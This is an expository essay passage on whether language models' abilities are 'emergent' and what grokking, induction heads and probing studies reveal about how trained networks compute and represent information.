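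Dennett thought comprehension came in degrees and was made up of many competences, none of which needed to comprehend anything on its own. On that view, a model could understand a question even though no single step in its calculation does, just as a person can understand English though no single neuron does. Whether it understands would depend on which competences it has and how they work together. Evolution is a process without understanding that has produced some things that understand and many more that don't. To find out whether a wasp knows what its nest is for, a biologist would have to damage the nest and see what the wasp does, or study its nervous system, because natural selection could have produced a wasp that knows or one that doesn't.

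## What emergence means and whether abilities appear suddenly

People often call an ability "emergent" when it appears in a network trained only to predict text. The word can mean that a large system needs a new level of description, that nobody trained the model for the ability, that the ability appeared suddenly as models grew, or that nobody could have predicted it. Readers can easily confuse evidence that one of these is true with evidence that another is.

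The idea of a new level of description comes from physics. In his 1972 essay "More Is Different", Philip Anderson argued that large collections of simple parts behave in ways that call for new concepts and laws. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, defines an emergent property by its novelty, meaning that the whole has it and the parts don't. He gives the example of gold, which is shiny although a single gold atom is not. He adds that neither unpredictability nor discontinuity has been shown to be necessary or sufficient for novelty. A sudden change can also be predictable, as when water freezes at a known temperature.

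Philosophers distinguish weak from strong emergence. A property is weakly emergent, in Mark Bedau's sense, if it follows from the parts and their rules but we can derive it only by simulating the system. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, people found by running it that one pattern of five cells keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles down. A property is strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in principle, from complete knowledge of the parts. David Chalmers thinks consciousness is the one clear case. A language model's answers can't be strongly emergent, because anyone with the weights and enough time could calculate them, as Searle would in his room. So strong emergence could matter only for the conscious experience of understanding.

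### Abilities that smaller models lacked

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. AI researchers use this definition most often. Wei, Tay and colleagues plotted test scores against the amount of computation used in training. On eight tasks, scores stayed close to random guessing over a wide range of computation and then rose well above that level.

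Three-digit addition is the best-known example. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) quotes figures from a survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025). A model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

A model's failure at a task doesn't prove that its design can't succeed. In the Word in Context test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, later beat chance without the changes they had proposed.

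Some techniques also helped only large models. Writing out intermediate steps improved results on maths word problems only when models had about 100 billion weights. Training on instructions worsened models with 8 billion weights or fewer, though other researchers soon got it to work in smaller models of a different design. Wei and colleagues therefore did not treat these sizes as fixed, and expected better data to lower some of them. A LLaMA model with 13 billion weights later beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion, on a broad set of exam questions. It was trained on more text but with less computation.

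### How the choice of score can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) traces many of these jumps to how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. If only a completely correct answer counts, the model's expected score is p¹⁰.

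| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the model gets rid of three of its five errors, but its score hardly leaves zero. Getting rid of almost all the rest takes the score from 11% to 90%. To connect this with size, Schaeffer and colleagues assumed that the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of weights N grows:

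loss = (N ÷ c)^α, p = e^(−loss), accuracy ≈ pⁿ

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, and c and α are constants, with α negative. The formula changes smoothly with size, but when n is large, a plot of accuracy against size looks like a jump.

The addition figures fit this explanation fairly well. If each answer has three digits and the model gets each digit right independently, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to getting about 22%, 43% and 93% of digits right. The largest model was also more than 13 times the size of the next one, so its score looks like a leap partly because there was no model in between. Digit accuracy actually rose more slowly between the two larger models, by about 44 percentage points per tenfold increase in size, than between the two smaller ones, where the rate was about 64 points.

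Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they rescored the same answers by how many tokens were wrong, the jumps became smooth improvements. They also added test questions, because a short test can miss a small ability. A model that gets one answer in a thousand right will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten. With more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

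Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had listed there appeared under two scores. One was exact match, which gives no credit for a partly correct answer. The other gives 1 if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise, so on a question with two options, raising the correct option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score from 0 to 1. Google's LaMDA models showed jumps under this second score, but the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answers. Schaeffer and colleagues could also create jumps on purpose. Networks that compress and restore small photographs improve smoothly with size, but they seem to acquire the ability suddenly if an image counts as restored only when its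 error is below a chosen limit.

This explains many jumps, but it doesn't make the all-or-nothing score wrong, since a phone number with one wrong digit reaches the wrong person. Berti and colleagues ask whether an ability is still emergent if it appears suddenly under one score and gradually under another. The finer score is needed to judge whether the network has changed in kind, but someone deciding whether to use a model for addition needs to know how many sums it gets completely right.

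Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six tasks, the loss on the correct answers fell while the usual scores stayed near chance. They still thought the lack of partial credit only partly explained the jumps, since it didn't account for the improvement in the intermediate steps. Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that language models can't have emergent abilities, and Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought their work had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump survives different scores, prompts and subsets of the questions, and whether a mechanism inside the model explains it.

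### Thresholds under smoother scores

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion weights on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted results on 12 tests against training loss instead of model size. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whether small and trained for longer or large and trained for less time. On eight tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which consisted of exam questions and maths word problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb.

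They repeated the analysis of the exam questions with continuous scores. The probability that the models gave to the correct option began to rise at the same threshold. The Brier score had started improving earlier, which might seem to support Schaeffer and colleagues. But a model that knows nothing and gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 has a Brier score of

(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × (0.25)² = 0.75

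where lower is better. A model that knows nothing but is always certain of some option averages 1.5. A model can therefore improve from 1.5 to 0.75 just by becoming less sure of its guesses, and the models in the experiment did not get below 0.75 until they reached the threshold.

Du and colleagues proposed calling an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This definition allows for the fact that a well-trained small model can beat a larger one. However, the loss depends on the tokenizer and the training text, so the threshold of 2.2 doesn't apply to models trained on other data. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found similar thresholds, at different values, for recalling sequences from earlier in the input, though the smallest model didn't always show them.

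These results are better evidence for a threshold than for a sudden jump. In Du and colleagues' experiment, scores climbed gradually once they rose above chance. Extrapolating from the flat part of such a curve still fails to predict the rise, but the bend doesn't show that the ability appeared all at once.

The number of layers in a transformer can set a sharper limit on what it can do. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studied a retrieval problem that a transformer needs a minimum number of layers to solve at a given difficulty. Changing how the task is scored can't remove that limit. It's less clear how often the limit matters for ordinary questions, because a model that writes out its reasoning runs through its layers again for each token.

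According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have also seen sharp changes within single training runs in continuous scores, the loss on individual examples and internal representations. They don't yet know which changes in behaviour reflect a change in the mechanism behind it.

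### Luck in training

Two networks with the same design and training data can turn out differently if their seeds differ. The seed is a number that determines the network's random starting weights and the random order of its training data. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained many copies of networks of different sizes on addition, then tested them on longer numbers than they had trained on. At many sizes, the copies' scores fell into a high cluster and a low one. A researcher who trained only one network of each size could see scores rise smoothly or jump suddenly as size increased, depending on the seeds.

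Suppose a network that acquires an ability scores 90% and one that doesn't scores 10%, and that the chance of acquiring it is 20% at the smallest size, 50% at the next and 80% at the largest. The average scores then rise steadily, from 26% to 50% to 74%. But someone who trained only one network of each size might well get 10%, 10% and 90%. Each network either has the ability or lacks it, while the chance of acquiring it grows gradually with size. Readers can't tell this gradual change from a real threshold in plots that show one model at each size, like those for GPT-3.

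*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined language models from the Pythia family, with ten training runs at each of five sizes. Some abilities appeared abruptly during training, when the network learned an attention pattern that the task required, and the timing depended on chance. This is better evidence of a real jump than a test score alone, because something identifiable changed inside the network. The largest of these models had only 410 million weights. Training ten copies of a leading model would be extremely expensive, so it is hard to tell how much chance affects leading models.

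### Learning a task from examples

Many of the tests that Wei and colleagues collected begin with a few solved examples, such as two sums with their answers. A model that works out the task from these examples, without any change to its weights, is doing in-context learning. Lu and colleagues argued in 2024 that supposedly emergent abilities come from a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. They thought that models trained to follow instructions draw on the same capacity even when the prompt contains no examples. If they are right, many separate jumps result from one general ability that improves predictably with size.

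Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, objects that we can't credit the ability to the examples instead of the model, because a network does nothing without an input, and nothing at the level of its neurons marks one part of the input as an example and another as the question. The model does perform the task, but this doesn't answer Lu and colleagues, because researchers can remove the examples and see whether the ability disappears. If it does, the model's ability is better described as picking up a task from examples than as knowing how to do it.

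Lu and colleagues' explanation still leaves room for emergence in some sense. Next-token prediction doesn't explicitly train a base model to learn from examples in a prompt, so the model gains that ability without anyone training for it. That ability is also more relevant to understanding than a score on addition, because the model has to work out what the person is asking for.

### Forecasting abilities

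Whether an ability is predictable depends on what the forecaster knows and how they measure the ability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites findings that, under controlled conditions, accuracy on a test often follows a simple power law in the amount of training computation. Developers can then estimate a large model's score before training it. Post-training makes this harder, because models trained with similar amounts of computation can end up with very different scores. The researchers therefore estimated the scores that the best models reach with a given amount of computation, instead of predicting one score for every model. Such a forecast still depends on someone choosing a test, so it can't reveal an ability that nobody has thought to test.

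Researchers can also watch for internal signs during training. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their seeds. The models learned to continue a repeated sequence at different times. This ability depends on a circuit called an induction head, and one component of the circuit forms earlier. The order in which that component formed across the runs predicted almost perfectly the order in which they acquired the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977. It typically gave 975 steps' notice, or about 15% of the training. A rule based on the loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice.

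Howe also designed an artificial language in which the early component was useful even without the full ability. In ten runs where the full ability could not develop, the component formed anyway, so treating it as a warning sign gave a false alarm every time. A signal that combined the component with more of the mechanism gave no false alarms. This kind of forecast therefore depends on knowing much about how the ability works, which researchers rarely do for large models.

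### The view from complexity science

Krakauer and colleagues think AI researchers have been using the word "emergence" too loosely. Two of them wrote the 2022 survey of the debate over whether language models understand. In their view, a system has emergent properties when a much shorter description is enough to predict what it does, so that most of the detail no longer matters. Engineers can calculate how water flows through a pipe from quantities such as pressure, without following any molecules. The change doesn't have to be sudden. They say that the term typically applies when at least some of these conditions hold:

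1. Scaling: adding more parts of the same general kind produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description.
2. Criticality: the system changes rapidly at some point, as water does when it freezes, and its new organisation needs a new description.
3. Compression: the system forms compressed internal representations and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
4. Novel bases: the system finds new basic elements, a kind of internal alphabet, for encoding regularities.
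5. Generalisation: what the system acquires from one task helps it with different tasks.

A jump in a test score doesn't meet any of these conditions by itself. Even criticality requires a new organisation inside the system. The comparison with freezing is also loose, because temperature is a single number, whereas the "scale" of a language model covers billions of interacting weights and a huge body of text. Krakauer and colleagues find internal world models more promising, such as the one in a network trained on Othello moves, but they consider that evidence incomplete too.

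They also distinguish two kinds of emergence by where the complexity comes from. A quartz crystal produces a voltage when squeezed, although its atoms follow simple rules and no one designed or trained it to do so. They call this "knowledge-out" emergence, because simple parts produce complex behaviour. Any emergence in organisms, brains, economies and language models is "knowledge-in", because these systems take in complex structure from their surroundings. Training adjusts each weight of a language model individually to fit a vast body of text, so a new ability might be something that training has in effect programmed into the network piece by piece, with no compact organisation behind it.

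The distinction exposes a weakness in the claim that language models are complex results of a simple process. Next-token prediction is a simple rule applied to complex text, and much of a model's complexity may come from that text. Krakauer and colleagues consider three ways this could happen: language might contain a nearly complete description of the world, mirror how people think, or act as a programming language for the network. They say there is no definitive evidence for any of the three. Still, the more a text already contains, the less surprising it is that a model trained on it can do so much.

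Krakauer and colleagues distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A pocket calculator has many capabilities but can't use one of its methods to devise another. Intelligence, as they define it, means solving a wide range of problems quickly and with little effort by using a few adaptable ideas, which they sum up as "less is more". Physicists, for example, have used the inverse-square law for gravity, electric forces and sound. People can also reorganise how their brains represent a task within minutes of hearing an instruction, while monkeys need long training to reach the same result. They say that no one has shown this in a language model, and conclude that such models have emergent capabilities at best.

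Their demand for evidence from inside the network is reasonable, but their case against intelligence in language models is weaker. Part of it concerns how much work an answer takes, but a student who needs ten pages for a two-page proof may still understand it. A model also responds to an instruction as soon as it appears in the input, without any change to its weights. Researchers could test whether the model's internal states reorganise as a person's do, and a lack of demonstrations isn't evidence that they don't. Language models have also solved new Olympiad problems, which a collection of calculators would make little progress on.

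Havlík defends emergence on other grounds. He points out that a network can recognise a cat although no single neuron can, and that nobody can work out a network's abilities from a description of its neurons. The only way to discover them is to train the network, which makes the abilities weakly emergent in Bedau's sense. He cites a finding that changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can affect the result as much as choosing all the starting weights afresh. He also points to grokking, in which a network suddenly generalises long after memorising its training examples.

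Havlík thinks definitions based on size, loss or sudden jumps capture only side effects. If engineers had built only large models, we would have no smaller models to compare them with and could not call any ability emergent in Wei and colleagues' sense, even though the same processes would have produced the abilities. This is a good objection to defining emergence by size.

Krakauer and colleagues look for a short description that predicts what the network will do, while Havlík stresses that there is no shortcut from the neurons to the abilities. Both can be true of one system, since physicists had useful laws of heat before they could relate them to the motion of molecules. But Havlík's sense of emergence is very broad. When GPT-2 completed "Three plus five equals" with "seven", its mistake was as hard to derive from individual neurons as GPT-3's correct sums were. Havlík lists understanding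 of meaning among the abilities that models have acquired through emergence, but if mistakes are emergent too, he needs a separate argument that models understand meaning.

### Why a jump would not show understanding

A sudden rise in a score shows when a model began to succeed, but not how. The table of ten-token answers applies equally to a model learning to calculate and to one memorising telephone numbers. In both, the chance of a completely correct answer stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. Krakauer and colleagues describe a computer program that works only once someone has written its last control loop. Its performance then jumps, but we wouldn't call the improvement emergent.

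Gradual progress is not evidence against understanding either. A pupil who gets a few more long divisions right each week may be coming to understand the method better.

*The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) argues that the only real way to tell whether a network has a new capability is to examine what has changed in its learned representations. This is too strict, because a good set of new questions can establish a capability. The claim is closer to the truth about understanding, although a model's pattern of errors can also reveal something about its method. Suppose a model adds the digits in each column correctly but never carries from the units or the tens. It would get about 30% of three-digit sums right, and its score would jump to 100% if it learned to carry. A model that memorised a random 30% of the sums and then the rest would have the same two scores. At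 30%, however, the first model would fail on exactly the sums that require such a carry, while the second model's failures would follow no pattern.

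## How a network in training moves from memorising to computing a rule

Small transformers trained on modular arithmetic can memorise their examples first and learn to calculate much later. In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 8 + 7 is 3 on a 12-hour clock. Researchers have worked out the rule that some of these networks learn, so they can follow the change from memorising to calculating step by step.

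### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of such calculations. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 6 comes after 5. For one task, division on a circle of 97 numbers, they trained a network on half of the possible questions and tested it on the other half. The network answered nearly all the training questions correctly within 1,000 steps of gradient descent. On the test questions, it improved very little until about 100,000 steps, and it needed almost a million to become nearly perfect.

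For nearly all of the first 100,000 steps, the network's loss on the test questions was rising, which would normally be a reason to stop training. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher discovered this effect, called grokking, after going on holiday and forgetting to stop a training run. The name comes from Robert Heinlein's word for an alien kind of deep understanding.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. In one task, when the network had between 25% and 30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the typical delay by 40–50%. For a few operations that were more complicated, the network never got beyond memorising, even with 95% of the table.

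### Adding with angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network has learned when this happens. They trained a one-layer transformer to add on a circle of 113 numbers. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the network trained on 30% of them, or about 3,800. It soon got all of these right, but it needed about 10,000 passes through them to get the rest right.

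The trained network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 8 is 240° and 7 is 210°. The network stores an angle as its cosine and sine, and combines two angles with formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 8 + 7, these give:

cos(x + y) = (−0.5)(−0.866) − (−0.866)(−0.5) = 0

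sin(x + y) = (−0.866)(−0.866) + (−0.5)(−0.5) = 1

The angle with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 is 90°, which is 3 o'clock. The calculation needs no separate step for going past 12, because 450° and 90° are the same direction.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and that of x + y. The right answer, 3, scores 1, but 2 and 4 both score 0.87. On a circle of 113 numbers, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, which is too close to 1 to be useful. The network solves this by running several clocks at different speeds and adding their scores. Suppose a second clock's hand moves 150° for each hour. On this clock, 3 scores 1 again but 2 and 4 score −0.87, so 3 totals 2 while 2 and 4 total 0. No other answer totals more than 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five clocks, whose hands moved 14,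 35, 41, 42 and 52 steps around the circle for each number.

The researchers tested whether the wave-like pattern in the network's activity helped produce the answer or was only a by-product. Removing the five clocks' contribution made the network do worse than random guessing, while removing everything else reduced its loss by 70%. Four more networks with different random starting weights used the same method, with three or four clocks each and mostly different speeds.

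*Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes later work that found networks using an alternative method called "pizza", and sometimes several methods in parallel. Multiplication on a circle at first seemed to need a messier procedure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to researchers using a mathematical tool suited to addition. Using a suitable tool, the paper found a network that multiplies by adding exponents, as a slide rule does. On a circle of 7 numbers, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, which is 1. Researchers may therefore miss a rule inside a network because they used an unsuitable tool.

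Beckmann and Queloz count a change like this as a step towards principled understanding, because a compact rule replaces a collection of memorised facts. The addition network does well on the compression test, since it learned to compute 12,769 sums from 3,800 examples. But its grasp of addition is very narrow. Its symbols have no connection with counting, and it would need new training to add on a circle of 114 numbers. Anyone who denies that a pocket calculator understands addition can also deny that this network does.

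### Why the memorised sums disappear

Once they knew the method, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much the network relied on it at each point in training. They found three phases:

1. **Memorising, up to about 1,400 passes.** The network learned the training sums, and removing the clock frequencies made little difference.
2. **Forming the circuit, from 1,400 to 9,400 passes.** The loss hardly changed on either the training or the test sums. But removing the clock frequencies did more and more damage to the answers on the training sums, so the network was gradually replacing memory with calculation.
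3. **Removing the memorised part, from 9,400 to 14,000 passes.** The weights shrank sharply, and the loss on the test sums suddenly dropped.

During the second phase, the network predicted better when the researchers kept only the clock frequencies. The memorised part was making its answers to new sums worse, so the test score stayed poor while the rule was forming and jumped only after most of the rule was in place.

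The memorised sums gave correct answers in training, so it may seem odd that training removed them. The reason is probably weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight a little at each step. With the settings in this experiment, the update was roughly:

new weight = 0.999 × old weight − a step that lowers the loss

A weight that no longer helps to lower the loss shrinks to 37% of its size after 1,000 steps and to less than 1% after 5,000. Memorising needs more weight for every additional sum, whereas the rule needs the same amount however many sums there are. Suppose memorising takes 1 unit of weight per sum and the rule takes 3,000 units in total. Memorising then takes less weight than the rule for 2,500 training sums, but more for 3,800. In the
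 second case, once the network has learned the rule, the weight used for memorising is unnecessary.

This fits what happened when the researchers varied the amount of data. Networks that trained on 10% or 20% of the sums never learned the rule, those with 30–50% learned it after a delay, and those with 60% or more learned it straight away. Without weight decay or a similar restraint, the networks didn't grok. But Nanda and colleagues call their evidence for the explanation only suggestive. Weight decay also can't be essential in every case, because Power and colleagues' division network grokked without it. Noise in training may have a similar effect, since it also helped their networks generalise.

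A delay before generalising doesn't by itself show that an algorithm has formed. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, traced grokking to the size of the weights, and could produce it on images and remove it from arithmetic tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it even in linear regression, which has no circuits to form. In modular addition, the evidence that the network computes a rule comes from analysing the network's internal workings, and the shape of the learning curve adds little.

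### Induction heads

Language models also learn a simple rule for continuing patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in a text, the model gives B a higher probability the next time A appears. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traces this rule to two attention heads (units that carry out part of the attention step) in different layers.

Suppose a story has already mentioned the Dursleys, and the tokenizer splits the name into "D", "urs" and "leys". The first head copies information about each token into the position after it, so the state at "leys" records that "urs" came before. When "urs" appears again, the second head, called the induction head, searches for an earlier position that records "urs" as the previous token, finds "leys" and raises that token's probability. This also works on a repeated string of random tokens that has never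 occurred in any text, so the heads can't be using a table of common phrases.

The researchers followed 34 transformers through training. In all those with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. In the same period, the models became much better at using context, which the researchers measured by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and stayed there for the rest of training. A difference of 0.4 means that the right token typically had about 1.5 times the probability at the later position. One-layer models, which can't pass the first head's result to a second, never improved in this way.

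The rule also produces new mistakes. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. Models became worse at predicting "Potter" there after they developed induction heads, because they predicted "Dursley" again.

Two experiments suggest that the induction heads cause the improvement. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that a single layer could do the first head's job, one-layer models improved too. When they removed the induction heads from small models made only of attention layers, almost all the benefit of context disappeared. They also proposed that looser versions of these heads, which match similar tokens as well as identical ones, do most of the in-context learning in large models. Their evidence for this was mainly correlational, and they had only 15 snapshots of training for the large models.

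### How two useless parts can form together

Neither head seems useful without the other, so it is puzzling that gradient descent builds them. Biologists answer the same puzzle about the eye by pointing to earlier stages that were useful in themselves, but Nanda and colleagues showed that this can't be the full answer here. They trained a network on random tokens with one repeated stretch. The previous token gives no clue to the next in such a text, so the first head can't lower the loss on its own, but the circuit still formed.

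They think the most likely explanation is that random starting weights already contain faint traces of both parts. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all earlier tokens picks up a little of the previous one, which makes a rough version of the second head slightly useful. For example, if the two parts have strengths x and y and the benefit is x × y, training strengthens each part at a rate proportional to the strength of the other. If both start at exactly zero, neither grows. If both start at 0.01, they grow together, doubling at regular intervals. The benefit rises from 0.0001 to 0.41 after six doublings, and three quarters of that comes from the last one. On a graph, the benefit would look flat for a long time and then jump.

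Faint signals take time to grow during training. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that, in a simplified setting, this time increases with the square of the length of the text, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time.

A network can learn a rule abruptly without memorising first. When Nanda and colleagues trained a network on new random sequences at every step, the circuit still formed suddenly, but training and test loss fell together. Grokking appeared only when they limited the training data to 512 sequences.

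### Many small jumps, or skills in combination

When the same researchers trained a network to add five-digit numbers, it learned each digit of the answer in a separate burst. These bursts appeared only as small bumps in the average loss, and one was invisible because it overlapped with another. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suggest that all of a language model's learning may happen in separate bursts like these. They use the word quanta for the facts and skills learned this way. The network either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently needed ones first.

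Suppose each prediction needs one quantum, and the kth most common is needed with a probability proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is a positive constant. If the loss is b on predictions whose quantum is missing and a on the others, then after n quanta:

average loss = a + (b − a) × (share of predictions that need a missing quantum) ≈ a + constant × n^(−α)

With α = 1, the first quantum is needed for 61% of predictions, the second for 15% and the third for 7%. Once the network has learned the first 10 quanta, 5.8% of predictions still depend on one it hasn't learned. That share falls to 0.6% after 100 quanta and 0.06% after 1,000. The average loss falls smoothly even though each prediction improves in a single jump.

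Michaud and colleagues confirmed this on an artificial problem with 500 tasks of different frequencies. Networks learned each task abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, and the total loss fell smoothly. The results were less clear in the Pythia language models, where the loss on some tokens dropped at a single model size but the loss on most fell at several. This fits the theory if most tokens need many quanta. But any gradual curve can be explained as a large number of hidden jumps, so gradual curves can't be evidence against the theory. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that the jumps are probably their riskiest assumption, and that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

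Better evidence for the theory that a network learns separate skills would come from finding those skills. Researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped them according to the weights each prediction depended on. In one group, the tokens continued a sequence of numbers, which looks like a real skill, but not every group was coherent. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with more training.

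Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, describe skills that improve gradually, without assuming any jumps. In their account, a passage calls for several skills at once. For example, to know who "they" are in "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", a reader needs grammar, a grasp of causes and some knowledge of councils and protests. Competence in each skill is a matter of degree, and it rises as the model's avoidable loss falls.

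Their main result is that a large enough model is at least as good with pairs of skills as a smaller one is with single skills. Suppose the smaller model makes mistakes on 10% of passages and the larger one on 5%. If we join the passages in pairs, the larger model makes a mistake in at most 10% of the pairs, even though each pair draws on twice as many skills. They estimate that halving the avoidable loss in this way takes about ten times the weights and data, and that another tenfold increase extends the result to groups of four skills.

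This matters because 10,000 skills form about 4 × 10¹⁴ groups of four, more than 25 times the number of tokens in the largest K2-Horizon model's main training run. A model that could handle even a tenth of these groups would have to combine skills in ways it had never seen. That would be a good argument against the claim that models only repeat their training data. But the result depends on assuming that the skills in each passage are chosen at random, and that mistakes on comprehension questions closely follow the avoidable loss. It also applies only to passages like those in the training text.

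Arora and Goyal deliberately leave out how a network combines skills, and Michaud and colleagues count both memorised facts and algorithms as quanta. Either theory could therefore be right about a model's loss curve whether the model calculates its answers or mostly recalls them.

### Whether full-size models do the same

One objection to the arithmetic experiments is that they differ greatly from the training of a language model. In the experiments, a tiny network is trained on a single task, with the same few thousand clean examples repeated thousands of times, while a language model is trained on most of its text about once, and that text covers a vast range of subjects. Analysing the addition network also took a great deal of manual work, and Nanda and colleagues' measurements apply only to that task.

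In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in ten training snapshots of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion weights. The loss on different groups of training passages settled at different times, and accuracy on related test questions rose later, so there was no single moment at which the whole model began to generalise. The delay was longer for harder material. OLMoE sends each token through a selection of smaller networks called experts, and the routes for different passages became more alike after the loss had settled, which suggests that the model was developing shared ways of processing them.

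The study calls a passage memorised once its loss is low and stays low. In a model that reads most passages only once, a passage can have low loss because it resembles others, so some of this "memorising" may already be generalisation. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, that Li and colleagues gave each snapshot extra training before testing it, so the delay may not come from the original training alone.

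Muckatira and colleagues tested their models on pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. They separated the pairs whose key phrase appeared word for word in the training text from those whose key phrase did not. For five kinds of grammar, models with 60 million weights reached 80% accuracy on the first group before the second. Random splits of the same pairs seldom produced as large a gap. The models learned from ordinary web text, which is closer to real training than learning from a table of sums.

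But the researchers had selected kinds of grammar in which they could measure a delay, and dropped a sixth kind that showed none. Phrases that occur in the training text are also likely to contain more common words, which could make them easier whether or not the model had memorised them. A phrase counted as seen even if it first appeared after the model had reached 80%. During the delay, the models did come to rely on a few attention heads to connect the word being tested with the word that determines its form. That looks like the beginning of a circuit for agreement, but nobody has worked out its steps as Nanda and colleagues did for addition.

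## What has been found inside trained models

A model with a circuit for agreement should contain some internal state that registers whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Researchers would say that this state represents the subject's number. Engineers often use "represent" for any internal activity that goes along with a property of the input, but philosophers usually ask for more. Millière and Buckner describe three conditions:

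1. Information: the state reliably carries information about the property.
2. Use: the system relies on that information, so altering the state alters its behaviour in a way that fits.
3. Error: the state can be wrong about the property.

Error is the hardest condition to account for. Smoke carries information about fire but can't misrepresent it. In a standard example, a nerve cell in a frog responds to flies and occasionally to bees. If the cell represented whatever triggered it, it would represent "fly or bee" and would never be wrong. To call its response to a bee a mistake, we need a reason to think the cell is for detecting flies, such as that evolution kept it because it helped frogs catch them. Training can provide a similar reason for a network's states, since it also keeps what works.

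### Testing for a representation

Researchers test the information condition with a probe, a small classifier that receives the network's internal state and has to name the property. A linear probe for the number of the subject computes

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + c

where the h's are the numbers in the state, and it answers "plural" if the score is positive. Researchers find the weights w and the constant c by training the probe on labelled sentences. If it then does well on new sentences, the state carries the information.

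The model might still not use that information. To find out, researchers erase it, leave the rest of the state unchanged, and check whether the model starts producing the wrong verbs. To test whether the information can be wrong, they examine a mistake the model made without intervention. Suppose it continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". If the probe reads the state as plural, and pushing the state towards singular makes the model write "is", then a wrong state probably caused the wrong verb. If the probe reads the state as singular, the mistake has another cause. Millière and Buckner treat a positive result as evidence rather than proof, because the test assumes that the state's function is to track the subject's number.

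*Representation in large language models* (2025) does not accept the error condition, though it keeps versions of the other two. It argues that a mostly inaccurate representation can still produce reliable success within a particular task, as a map with most of its streets in the wrong place may still get a driver to one address. This is a good reason not to expect every inaccuracy to cause a failure. But an account of understanding still needs the error condition, because a state can be right about the subject of a question only if it could also be wrong about it.

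### A board inside a network

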